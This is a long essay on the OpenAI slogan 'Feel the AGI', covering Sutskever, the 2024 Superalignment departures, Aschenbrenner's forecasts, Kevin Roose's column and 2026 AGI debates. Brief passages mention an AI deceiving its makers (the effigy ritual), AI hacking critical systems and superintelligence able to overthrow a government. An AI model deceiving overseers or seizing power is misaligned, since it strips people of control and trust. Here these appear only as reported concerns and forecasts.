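# "Feel the AGI": the OpenAI slogan and the attitude it names

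## The chant at OpenAI and what the phrase means

"Feel the AGI" is a slogan from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Someone who feels the AGI treats its arrival as real and near in their reactions and plans, rather than only agreeing, if asked, that it will probably happen. People most associate the phrase with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024. Later, researchers leaving the company used it in their farewells, a newspaper columnist used it in addressing the general public, and people in the industry now use it about new products.

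OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its mission is to build AGI and ensure that it "benefits all of humanity" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Sutskever arrived with one of the strongest reputations in the field. In 2012, he had built AlexNet with Alex Krizhevsky and their adviser Geoffrey Hinton. The success of this image-recognition network persuaded many researchers that large neural networks running on graphics chips would work. According to *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025), Elon Musk personally recruited Sutskever to OpenAI three years later, and he went on to lead its efforts to develop AGI. His record gave colleagues a reason to take him seriously when he told them that AGI was close.

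### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." The definition is open to dispute, partly because work includes plumbing and nursing. A program that outperformed every desk analyst might still fall short, depending on how one adds up the value of different jobs. "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs constant steering, but it doesn't specify how much steering is too much. A definition based on cognitive tasks would leave out physical jobs, so AI could meet it years earlier.

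People disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. The writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. At the start of 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed with him and added that the field should set clearer milestones regardless. A month later Wong (2026), in The Atlantic's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, described how far the forecasts of AI company heads had diverged. Less than two years before, they had given fairly similar forecasts of the late 2020s. Now some expected very powerful systems by the end of 2026, others expected to wait a decade or more, and a third group thought AGI had already arrived. Some of this disagreement must come from people putting dates on different events.

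Sutskever has his own complaint about the term "AGI". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that people coined it as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as a program that could beat Kasparov at chess but do nothing else. He thinks the reaction went too far. If AGI means a machine that can already do everything, then "a human being is not an AGI", since any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and learns a job by doing it. He expects to build something closer to a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old, who knows little at first but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor, and any date he gives is for a system of that kind.

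### The party, the emoji and the effigy

The wider public heard about the slogan in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, when Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described it in The Atlantic article "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI". They wrote that Sutskever constantly repeated "feel the AGI" and led employees in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party, at the California Academy of Sciences in San Francisco. Staff liked the phrase enough to make a "Feel the AGI" reaction emoji for Slack, the company's chat program. Three employees who had worked with Sutskever told Hao and Warzel that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader.

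The same article reports that, according to two people familiar with the event, Sutskever commissioned a wooden effigy from a local artist for a retreat of the company's leaders and then set fire to it. The effigy represented an "unaligned" AI, meaning one that does not pursue what its makers want. Hao added more detail in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), writing that the figure stood for an AGI that OpenAI had built and believed to be good but then discovered was deceiving them, and that Sutskever told the group it was their duty to destroy it.

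The programmer Willison (2023), in *20th November 2023*, called the Atlantic article outstanding reporting and noted that it drew on Hao's research for the book, for which she interviewed about 90 current and former employees. But Hao and Warzel did not name their sources for the party scene or the burning, and later retellings have blurred the details. MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* placed the chanting at "team meetings", and presented that only as hearsay. Sutskever may have chanted in both places, or a writer may have misremembered the party.

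Josh Achiam, who joined OpenAI in 2017 and is now its chief futurist, recalled that in the early days Sutskever would climb on tables to give impassioned speeches about the approaching science-fiction-like future. His recollection appears in *Ilya Sutskever would get up on tables to give speeches*, a news item from the coverage of Musk's legal fight with Altman. It doesn't include the slogan, but it makes the party scene easier to believe.

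### Three meanings

None of this reporting specifies what people are supposed to feel. In March 2025 a user of LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and reasoning, admitted to loving the phrase and using it about friends without being able to define it. The answers in the thread, *What is the best / most proper definition of “Feeling the AGI” there is?* (2025), differ.

One commenter said that a person feels the AGI if they can picture its consequences at full scale. That means picturing billions and then trillions of autonomous, brilliant, entrepreneurial agents covering the planet with robot factories and chip factories, rather than a better chatbot and some lost call-centre jobs. The commenter called this "a low bar", since a person can clear it and still be wrong about what happens, but excluded any economist who expects AGI to raise growth by less than 50 percentage points. That exclusion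 is odd, because it rules out an economist who has pictured the robot factories in detail and concluded that something will slow them down.

Another commenter thought the phrase was about memory, or in their word "salience". Many people agree, when reminded, that AI will probably transform the world, then go back to writing twenty-year plans in which it doesn't. Someone who feels the AGI remembers this without being reminded. This is the most useful of the definitions because one can check it against people's behaviour, by seeing whether their plans account for AGI.

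A less friendly answer was that the phrase describes people who hold short timelines (they expect AGI soon) because of a feeling they picked up from those around them, in what economists call an information cascade. On this view, it doesn't describe people who reached the same date by studying the evidence and building a detailed model of it. Someone objected that they had thought carefully about timelines and also felt the AGI, and that a conclusion of that size "deserves a reaction". The reply was that the test had always been whether the forecast rested on emotion, not whether the forecaster felt any.

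So a person can imagine AGI at full scale and plan around it while basing their estimate of when it will arrive on an argument. Sutskever had come close to this by 2025. He talked about AI workers learning every job in the economy, and he had organised a company around superintelligence (AI much more capable than the most capable humans). He also defended a fairly cautious timeline by pointing to a specific weakness in current models.

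### The charge of religion

Critics mostly have the mood in mind, and they describe it in religious terms. In the Democracy Now! interview *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, Hao spoke of "quasi-religious movements" in Silicon Valley. She told TechCrunch she had interviewed people whose "voices were shaking from the fervor of their beliefs in AGI." The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* had made the comparison earlier, around the time of Altman's firing, saying that Silicon Valley treated AGI as "a prophetic inevitability" and argued only about how to manage it.

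Hao's most quoted evidence comes from a meeting between Sutskever and a group of new researchers in the summer of 2023. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reproduces much of her account from The Atlantic. Sutskever began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and a researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever answered, and he added that going in would be optional. The same researcher told Hao that Sutskever was one of a group who believe that building AGI "will bring about a rapture", and the researcher meant "rapture" literally.

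The bunker remark is better sourced than the rapture remark. Hao heard about it from a researcher who was in the room, and two other sources said that Sutskever often brought up the bunker. Sutskever's reason for it was worldly, if arguably grandiose: governments everywhere would want a technology that powerful, and the scientists who understood it would need protection. The rapture remark is one unnamed person's description of what other people believe, so it is poor evidence of what Sutskever thought. Hetzner and Ivanova asked both him and OpenAI for comment, outside normal hours, and got no answer.

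The effigy is awkward evidence too. It was certainly a ritual, but the company's chief scientist was acting out the failure of the thing he hoped to build, in front of the people who would have to notice that failure. Hao reports that by that summer the chief scientist was spending half his time on AI safety, and seemed to those around him more excited and more afraid than ever.

The main reply to the charge is that a ritual cannot make a belief false. If AGI were a few years off, the people building it would probably be emotional about it, and some would probably behave oddly. A Slashdot reader compared Sutskever to Newton, who was brilliant but also searched old texts for the date of the rapture. The reader meant this unkindly, but the comparison supports the reply equally well, since people don't judge Newton's mechanics by his study of scripture.

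The chanting makes insiders' agreement weaker evidence that AGI is near. Agreement among a hundred engineers would be impressive if each had reached that conclusion by looking at the results. It counts for less if they picked up the belief from one another at a party, and outsiders have trouble telling which happened.

This reply doesn't answer the novelist Robin Sloan's complaint in *Winter Garden*, which is about how the belief is used. If AGI is always about to arrive, people can always justify spending a bit more money and electricity on it. Sloan calls this "any-minute-now millenarianism", after the old expectation of a sudden and total new age, and proposes to end it by declaring that today's models are AGI and asking what to do now. This works against anyone who uses AGI mainly as a promise, but less well against someone who expects something specific that today's models can't do.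 By 2025, Sutskever was saying what that was.

### Sutskever after OpenAI

Sutskever had joined the board's move against Altman, and within days wrote that he deeply regretted it. Fortune reported that the investor Marc Andreessen asked, "What did Ilya see?" and that Musk wondered aloud what had scared him. Hao's sources later gave a more ordinary explanation than a secret breakthrough. They said Sutskever had come to think that Altman's conduct was slowing the research and making decisions about safety worse. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) to build superintelligence without the distraction of selling products first.

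In the November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research, from about 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. In the second period, companies expected a bigger network with more data and computing power to get better at everything. They loved this approach because it made spending predictable. But the supply of data is finite, and Sutskever did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He therefore saw the field returning to an age of research, "just with big computers."

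His reason was that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people." He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique; the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he said current models are like a more extreme version of the first. That would explain why they did so well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduced a second one, and then brought back the first when asked to fix the second.

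Evolution might explain some of the human advantage in skills like seeing and walking, which developed over hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and coding efficiently, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. This suggested to Sutskever that humans have a better way of learning in general. He thought machines could have it too, but declined to say how. He said current methods would "go some distance and then peter out."

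Patel asked when a system that learns as well as a human, and goes on to become superhuman, would arrive. Sutskever answered "I think like 5 to 20" years, or between 2030 and 2045. He did not explain how he arrived at those numbers. The argument about generalisation supports the claim that something is missing but gives little basis for estimating how long it will take to find, so the range may still rest partly on feeling.

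It is hard to say how far Sutskever had moved. Hinton and another person told Hao that in 2023 he believed AGI was imminent. Yet in an earlier interview with Patel, while still at OpenAI, Sutskever had predicted "a good multi-year window" in which AI would be very valuable without being AGI.

He also returned to the old slogan in 2025, saying, "It's very hard to feel the AGI." He compared it to being young and trying to imagine life as a frail old person. You can talk about it, but then you come back to a reality in which it isn't so. He thought most people who work on AI couldn't imagine it either. As a remedy, he now favoured showing people powerful AI in stages, which he said might change SSI's plan of going straight to superintelligence. He said an essay about what AI will do is interesting, but seeing an AI do it is "incomparable".

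He has said little publicly since then. In July 2026 SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported a deal to give SSI about ten times its existing computing power. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. This fits his argument in the interview that a small company could test an idea with modest computing power but would want much more to build the best system. SSI had not yet released any notable models or papers. In late August an investor, Gavin Baker, said that a first model was days away, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Sutskever kept quiet, and much of the rest of that report was speculation about a model that keeps learning after its training ends.

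In 2025 he told Patel that it would be "materially helpful" to cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, though he wasn't sure how. He also predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" once their systems began to feel powerful. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 30 November 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of his old company OpenAI, now favour a similar limit. AI laboratories would jointly cap the intelligence of their systems and would have to put safeguards in place before raising the cap.

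## Departing researchers who asked for seriousness, 2024

Jan Leike left OpenAI with Sutskever in May 2024. The two had led the Superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI much smarter than themselves. According to Fortune (2024), Leike announced his departure immediately after Sutskever did, writing "I resigned." Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders had already left that year. OpenAI had also reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked with the team, for leaking information.

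Leike gave his reasons a few days later in a thread on X. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. At the end, he told his remaining colleagues to "learn to feel the AGI" and to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're building". Fast Company Middle East gives this wording; Fortune (2024) has "doing" instead of "building", probably a copying slip. He also told them they could "ship" the cultural change that OpenAI needed, using the software industry's word for releasing a product.

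### The slogan as a reproach

The slogan had been a cheer at the 2022 holiday party. Leike made it a criticism with the word "learn", which implies that the staff of a company founded to build AGI didn't feel it yet. He probably reasoned that people who really expected to build AGI would put a lot of effort into making it safe. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to superalignment, but less than a year later the team was complaining of a shortage. So he probably concluded that his colleagues weren't planning as if AGI was coming, even if they agreed that it was and chanted about it.

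Leike was asking for both belief and caution, but a person can have one without the other. Someone could feel the AGI as strongly as he did and still want to release products quickly, because they expect the safety problems to be easy or fear that a less careful company will get there first. Leike's complaint about computing power was stronger, since OpenAI had promised a specific amount.

Altman replied, "He's right," and added that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. On the day of the thread, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research.

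### Aschenbrenner's feeling and his argument

Less than three weeks later, Aschenbrenner (2024) published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page appeal for the same seriousness, written for readers well beyond OpenAI. He dedicated it to Sutskever and thanked Leike, among others, for formative discussions. He uses "situational awareness" to mean understanding how soon AI will bring change and how large that change will be.

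The essay's last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, echoes the idea behind the slogan. Aschenbrenner recalls that a few years earlier he had taken AGI seriously but only in the abstract, "quarantined in models and probability estimates", and that it had since become "extremely visceral". He felt he could basically name the chip cluster developers would train AGI on, the rough mix of algorithms they would use and the people who would matter. The newsletter AGI Friday applied the slogan to him in *Retrospective Book Review*, its autumn 2025 assessment of his predictions, writing that he was, "as they say, feeling the AGI".

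All that detail explains why AGI felt real to Aschenbrenner, but it is a poor guide to whether he was right. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but adds another claim that could be false. To his credit, he doesn't ask readers to trust the feeling. He says his case for AGI by 2027 "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

The lines show growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or tenfold increases, so half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing by about half an OOM a year. Better algorithms contributed roughly as much again, because they let developers reach the same performance with less computing. Multiplied together, the two gains increase what he calls "effective compute" by about one OOM a year, or 10,000-fold over four years.

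His headline figure for the four years from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 is about 100,000-fold. The table compares the plain trend with his own estimates in orders of magnitude (OOMs).

| | Half an OOM a year each, for four years | His estimate, GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | His estimate, GPT-2 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2 | 2 to 3 | about 3.5 to 4 |
| Algorithms | 2 | 1 to 3 (best guess 2) | 1 to 2 |
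| Effective compute | 4 | 3 to 6 (best guess 5) | 4.5 to 6 |

His best guess for algorithms is that the trend continues. To reach 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in total, computing power would have to supply the other 3, which would take a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. He calls an increase of 3 in computing power "plausible" and an increase of 2 "very likely". Part of the difference may come from the starting date. In a later chapter he counts from OpenAI's 2022 training cluster for GPT-4 rather than from the model's release in 2023, and on that schedule computing power would be up by 2.5 to 3 OOMs by the end of 2027.

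At one OOM a year, the missing factor of ten changes the date by only a year. It matters more to his central comparison. He tells readers to expect another jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he estimates took at least 4.5 OOMs. The trend alone gives 4, so his prediction also depends on the very expensive cluster.

### From effective compute to AGI

Effective compute measures what developers put into a model, so Aschenbrenner has to estimate separately what the model could do if the 100,000-fold increase arrives on time. He does this by comparing models to students. In his comparison, GPT-2 was roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler, so another jump of that size should produce something like a PhD or an expert.

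He had some reason to trust the trend. In 2021, when researchers released MATH, a test of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, the best models solved about 5% of them. A year later the best models solved 50%, above the top of the range professional forecasters had given. By the time of the essay, they solved over 90%.

Comparing models to students of different ages is weaker evidence than the test scores, and he admits that the comparison is "difficult and flawed". Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, pointed out that models and teenagers are good at different things. A typical high-schooler can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but won't recommend thickening pizza sauce with glue. If the two kinds of ability don't lie on one scale, nobody can predict the next level from the earlier ones.

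Aschenbrenner also relies on improvements that he leaves out of the OOM count. These "unhobbling" gains come from giving a model tools, a longer memory, or the chance to reason step by step before it answers. GPT-4 could make coherent use of a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, which he equates with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be like several months. He suggests that this increase might be worth as much as 3 OOMs of training, if a relationship that a researcher found in the board game Hex also held for language models. That is a big assumption, but his automated researcher depends on the chatbot becoming an agent that can work alone for weeks.

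Data could also limit progress, because developers were already training on much of the useful text on the internet. Aschenbrenner says that without something new "we'd plateau", but he expects the labs to find a solution because they have got past every other supposed barrier. Kannegieter called this faith, and it is at least a different kind of argument from extrapolating a trend. The trend in computing power can be used to predict how many chips people will buy, but not whether someone will invent a better way to learn from scarce data.

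Events since then have supported the forecast more than some of its critics. Kannegieter wrote that large language models "can't reason", which looked wrong within about a year, when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But much of the progress came from unhobbling. The *Retrospective Book Review* found GPT-4.5, a larger base model, underwhelming, but considered o3, which reasons at length before answering, at least as big a leap as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It left open whether Aschenbrenner should count as vindicated if the predicted jump came entirely from unhobbling. I think most readers would still give him a good deal of credit, though less for his straight-line extrapolations. By late 2025 even Sutskever had stopped expecting scale alone to be enough.

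Aschenbrenner is easier to hold to account than most people who say AGI is near, because his forecast has a time limit. He thinks the current pace depends on one-time gains, such as raising the budget for a model from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, or designing chips specially for AI, so growth would have to slow after the early 2030s. If AGI hasn't arrived within five to ten years of the essay, he says, "it might be a long way out".

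### The few hundred who understand

Aschenbrenner writes that "perhaps a few hundred people" have situational awareness, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, and that he is one of them. He doesn't say how he counted, and the number would be hard to check because he describes them as people who "realize what's about to hit us". That description excludes experts who followed the whole argument and rejected it. There were plenty of such experts in June 2024. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, described his view as a minority one in the industry, where the wider consensus was that AGI would not develop from the chatbots of the time.

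This invites the charge of in-group signalling, or professing a belief to show that one belongs. Aschenbrenner does write like an insider. He judges outsiders by whether they are "AGI-pilled" and says he knows, or is one introduction away from, everybody who could plausibly run a government AGI project. But the charge fits some believers better than others. He says people had derided this group as crazy a few years earlier, so anyone who spoke up then faced ridicule, whereas by 2024 the same opinion could help someone get a job in San Francisco.

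Sincere people can also end up agreeing for bad reasons. An information cascade, in which people copy earlier believers and set aside their own evidence, can happen even if everybody reasons well. For example, people in a queue might each have to announce whether AGI is near, starting from even odds. Each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and hears the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them. Anyone left undecided goes with their own clue.

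The first person's clue suggests that AGI is near, so they say yes. The second person's clue suggests the same, so they also say yes. If it had suggested the opposite, the two clues would have cancelled out, and the second person would have followed their own and said no. Both verdicts therefore reveal the clues behind them. The third person's clue suggests that AGI is not near. This cancels one of the earlier clues and leaves one in favour, which makes the probability that AGI is near 70% (in odds, 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3). The third person should therefore say yes, even though their own clue points to no.

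The fourth person can't tell that the third had any doubts, so they are in the same position, and so is the hundredth. An outsider who hears a hundred people say yes has heard only two clues, which together justify about 84% confidence. A hundred independent clues that agreed would justify near-certainty. About one time in six, a queue like this settles on the wrong answer, and everyone after that repeats it.

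AI researchers argue and show one another their results rather than just announcing conclusions in turn, and a cascade breaks down once people share their evidence. Aschenbrenner's graphs help because readers can check them without relying on who else believes. But he also lists "SF-gossip" among his sources, and people who gossip tend to pass on a conclusion without the evidence for it.

Selection would produce agreement about AGI inside AI labs even if colleagues never influenced each other. People who think AGI is near apply to work at the labs, and people who think it's a fantasy mostly do something else, so a survey inside a lab would find many believers. The departures of 2024 were a second round of selection. Leike and his colleagues did not leave because they had stopped believing in AGI. The company still had many believers after they left, but it had lost some of the worried ones,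 who were the most likely to act on Leike's advice.

By the time the essay came out, Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, and Axios warned that he was "not a disinterested party". He is open about his financial interest, mentioning that he bet heavily on the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023 and hinting to readers that the coming boom is "not even close to fully priced in". An AI investor who backs an opinion with money probably holds it sincerely, but he can also profit when other people come to share it, whether or not AGI ever arrives. Nvidia's shares had risen a long way by the autumn of 2025, which is good evidence that he was right about spending on chips but much weaker evidence that he was right about AGI.

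The best defence of the few hundred is that they had seen things others hadn't, because lab staff use models months before the public does and know which experiments worked. If they agree for that reason, their agreement is informative, and Kevin Roose would rely on it in his newspaper column the following year. In mid-2024, however, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. Kannegieter quoted her remark to argue against Aschenbrenner.

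Murati's remark doesn't quite settle the question. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, which is close to what Aschenbrenner had described in June. People who had watched that work had better grounds for optimism than anyone judging by the free version of ChatGPT. But Aschenbrenner can't easily claim this advantage for his essay, because he says it is based entirely on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and gossip.

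### When Washington would feel it

Aschenbrenner expected the feeling to spread to Washington. In the chapter *The Project*, he forecasts that "somewhere around 26/27 or so" the mood there will turn sombre, and that people "will start to viscerally feel what is happening" and be scared. He draws on the Manhattan Project and the spring of 2020, when American officials went from playing down Covid to shutting down the country within weeks. He expects the same shift with AI once the trend is impossible to miss and somebody has seen a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself.

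In his scenario, Congress soon spends trillions on chips and power, the leading labs "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He expects some form of government AGI project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a prediction, though he also argues that startups can't guard such a technology against spies or be trusted to command it. Kannegieter worried about what officials would do if they felt all this and the timeline was wrong. Leaders who believe the next three years will decide everything "could potentially rationalize almost anything".

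By early December 2026 the forecast looked partly right about government involvement and mostly wrong about the mood. On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The name is weak evidence that Trump had come around to Aschenbrenner's view, because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all kinds of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

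The companies haven't merged or moved to a secure site in the desert. In late September they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

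Even so, Aschenbrenner may have been right to put "voluntary" in quotation marks. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, which Lawfare discusses in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials who can do that already have a good deal of control over private labs. Aschenbrenner allowed until 2028 for the project, so that part of his forecast is still open.

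## Kevin Roose's 2025 column and its critics

Kevin Roose, who writes about technology for The New York Times, took the slogan to a much larger audience on 14 March 2025. His column that day was headlined "Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I." (and also "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready."). A few months earlier, he had posted that people at parties had twice that month asked him, "are you feeling the AGI?" The journalist Max Read quotes the post in his newsletter *The AI backlash backlash*.

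The column's argument has three premises:

1. The people closest to AI are alarmed by how fast it is improving.
2. The models keep getting better.
3. Preparing too much for AGI costs less than preparing too little.

Roose concludes that everyone should start preparing for AGI now. He cites the alarm among AI insiders and the improvement in models as evidence that AGI is fairly likely to come soon, and he argues that preparing too much is better than preparing too little. AGIRecord, a website that tracks AGI forecasts, quotes him as writing that even if AGI came in 2036 rather than 2026, "I believe we should start preparing for it now."

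### Alarm among insiders

Roose wrote that the employees and executives of the leading AI labs "tend to be the most worried about how fast it's improving". He thought their early access to new models gave them the best information. Ed Zitron, a fierce critic of the AI industry, quotes these lines in *Optimistic Cowardice* and replies that the same people profit when everyone else believes AI is improving. He adds that Roose had written a sympathetic guide to cryptocurrency seven months before the exchange FTX collapsed. The guide is a reason to check Roose's sourcing, but it is weak evidence about AI.

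Roose anticipated the objection. He wrote that even without everyone who had a stake in the outcome, there were "enough credible independent voices with short A.G.I. timelines" to take seriously. Zitron also quotes this but doesn't really answer it. A better answer would be that the independent voices may have got their timelines from insiders, and that labs mostly hire people who already believe in AGI.

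Read objects that insiders "have been whispering stuff like this for years". Their alarm or excitement is evidence that AGI is near only if they would be calmer when it was far away. If they sound the same every year, an outsider can learn very little about 2025 from how they sound that year.

Some of the alarm in 2026 is harder to dismiss as marketing. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere were warning about their own technology, and that some had quit in protest. People who give up jobs at AI labs are probably not doing it to promote the technology. By September the companies themselves were asking for restraint, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But in the same article, the politician Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory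 outside audits in several states. An executive's call for rules is weaker evidence of concern than a researcher's resignation if the executive's company is opposing those rules.

### Whether the models kept improving

As evidence that models were improving, Roose cited rising test scores, including in olympiad mathematics, and the fact that researchers had to write harder tests. He said that newer models made things up less often and advised readers to "talk to a programmer", though Zitron complained that Roose didn't quote one. Zitron also distrusted the scores, since a company that knows the answers to a test can train its model to give them. The models also still failed at simple tasks. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's quiz of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 confidently made up an answer 37% of the time.

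Zitron was right that the column offered little support for its claim, but the claim has held up well. Read also wrote that month, wrongly, that evidence of a slowdown was gathering.

Mathematics is a good test because an unsolved problem has no known answer for a company to train on. In August 2026, the mathematician Litt wrote in *The End of Mathematics* that "a massive explosion of mathematical outputs" was just beginning. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the next month, helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

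The implications for other kinds of work are less clear. Litt sketched a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls anyway. He didn't predict this, but his scenario illustrates how a field can produce many more results without benefiting proportionally.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Sutskever, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thought automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

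His change of mind came partly from watching AI in "verifiable domains", where someone can check whether an answer is right. Much of AI research is like this, since researchers can test whether a new training method improves the model. But in a lot of other work, such as hiring or foreign policy, nobody can quickly check whether a decision was right. Generalizing from AI research to every field therefore needs more support than generalizing from mathematics to AI research.

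A reader named Jim, who uses AI at work every day, told Patel that "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel partly agreed, saying he had argued for a year and a half that the models lack basic abilities to learn and that this makes them less productive. He called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

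The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he put the chance at around 20% that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation presumably includes physical work, which makes it harder to reach than AGI, so Erdil could consistently expect AGI some years earlier.

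Others' views are closer to Kokotajlo's. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. All these people have seen the same results in mathematics and agree that the models are improving, but they differ by more than a decade about when the improvement will reach everything else.

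### What preparing costs

Roose's comparison of costs has to persuade readers who doubt his dates, so a numerical example is useful. Suppose a government can prepare for AGI for $2 billion, and being unprepared would cost the country $50 billion. Assume for now that preparing prevents the whole loss. If AGI arrives with probability p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × $50 billion, while preparing costs $2 billion whether or not AGI arrives. The two are equal when p is 2/50, or 4%, so the government should prepare if p is higher than that.

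If p is Erdil's 20%, doing nothing has an expected cost of $10 billion, five times the price of preparing. Kokotajlo's estimate strengthens the case for preparing but doesn't change the decision. In their debate, the two agreed that society needs a plan, whichever of them is right about the odds.

If preparation costs $20 billion, the break-even point rises to 40%, so Kokotajlo should still prepare and Erdil shouldn't. Even a modest programme can cost that much if it runs long enough. In Roose's slow case, $2 billion a year until 2036 comes to roughly $20 billion, and some of the early money would go on training people for jobs that no longer exist by then. A government that knew AGI was coming in 2036 would probably save most of the money by waiting until a year or two before. Starting now makes sense because nobody knows the date, or because some preparations, like changing what schools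 teach, take a decade.

Preparation might also help the companies. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people most vocal about AGI's existential risks have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. In the example, suppose the $2 billion programme prevents only half the loss, and the excitement around it helps AI companies raise money and reach AGI sooner. The expected cost with the programme is $2 billion plus p × $25 billion. If p stays at 20%, that is $7 billion, still less than the $10 billion expected cost of doing nothing. But if the programme pushes p above 32%, the country would be better off without it.

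A newspaper column won't raise the probability of AGI by twelve percentage points, but subsidies for data centres, which a government could also describe as preparation, might have a larger effect. Roose's premise best supports measures that are inexpensive or worth taking anyway. Better defences against hackers, for example, are useful with or without AGI, so preparing in this way adds almost no extra expense.

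### Read's case against the word

Read gave a fuller reply to Roose and other journalists that April, in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025). He objected to the term "AGI" and was not claiming that AI is useless. He had said in his newsletter that it was much more reliable than in 2022 and that he used it for transcripts.

"I don't think it means anything," he said. No widely accepted definition includes a measurable test for whether AGI has arrived. One of the few testable definitions he had found was in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which reportedly tied AGI to the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits.

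People have since come no closer to agreeing on what counts as AGI. In September 2026, Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AI had reached AGI years ago by some older definitions but still lacked essential faculties by others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him AGI had arrived with the first large language models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thought a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet.

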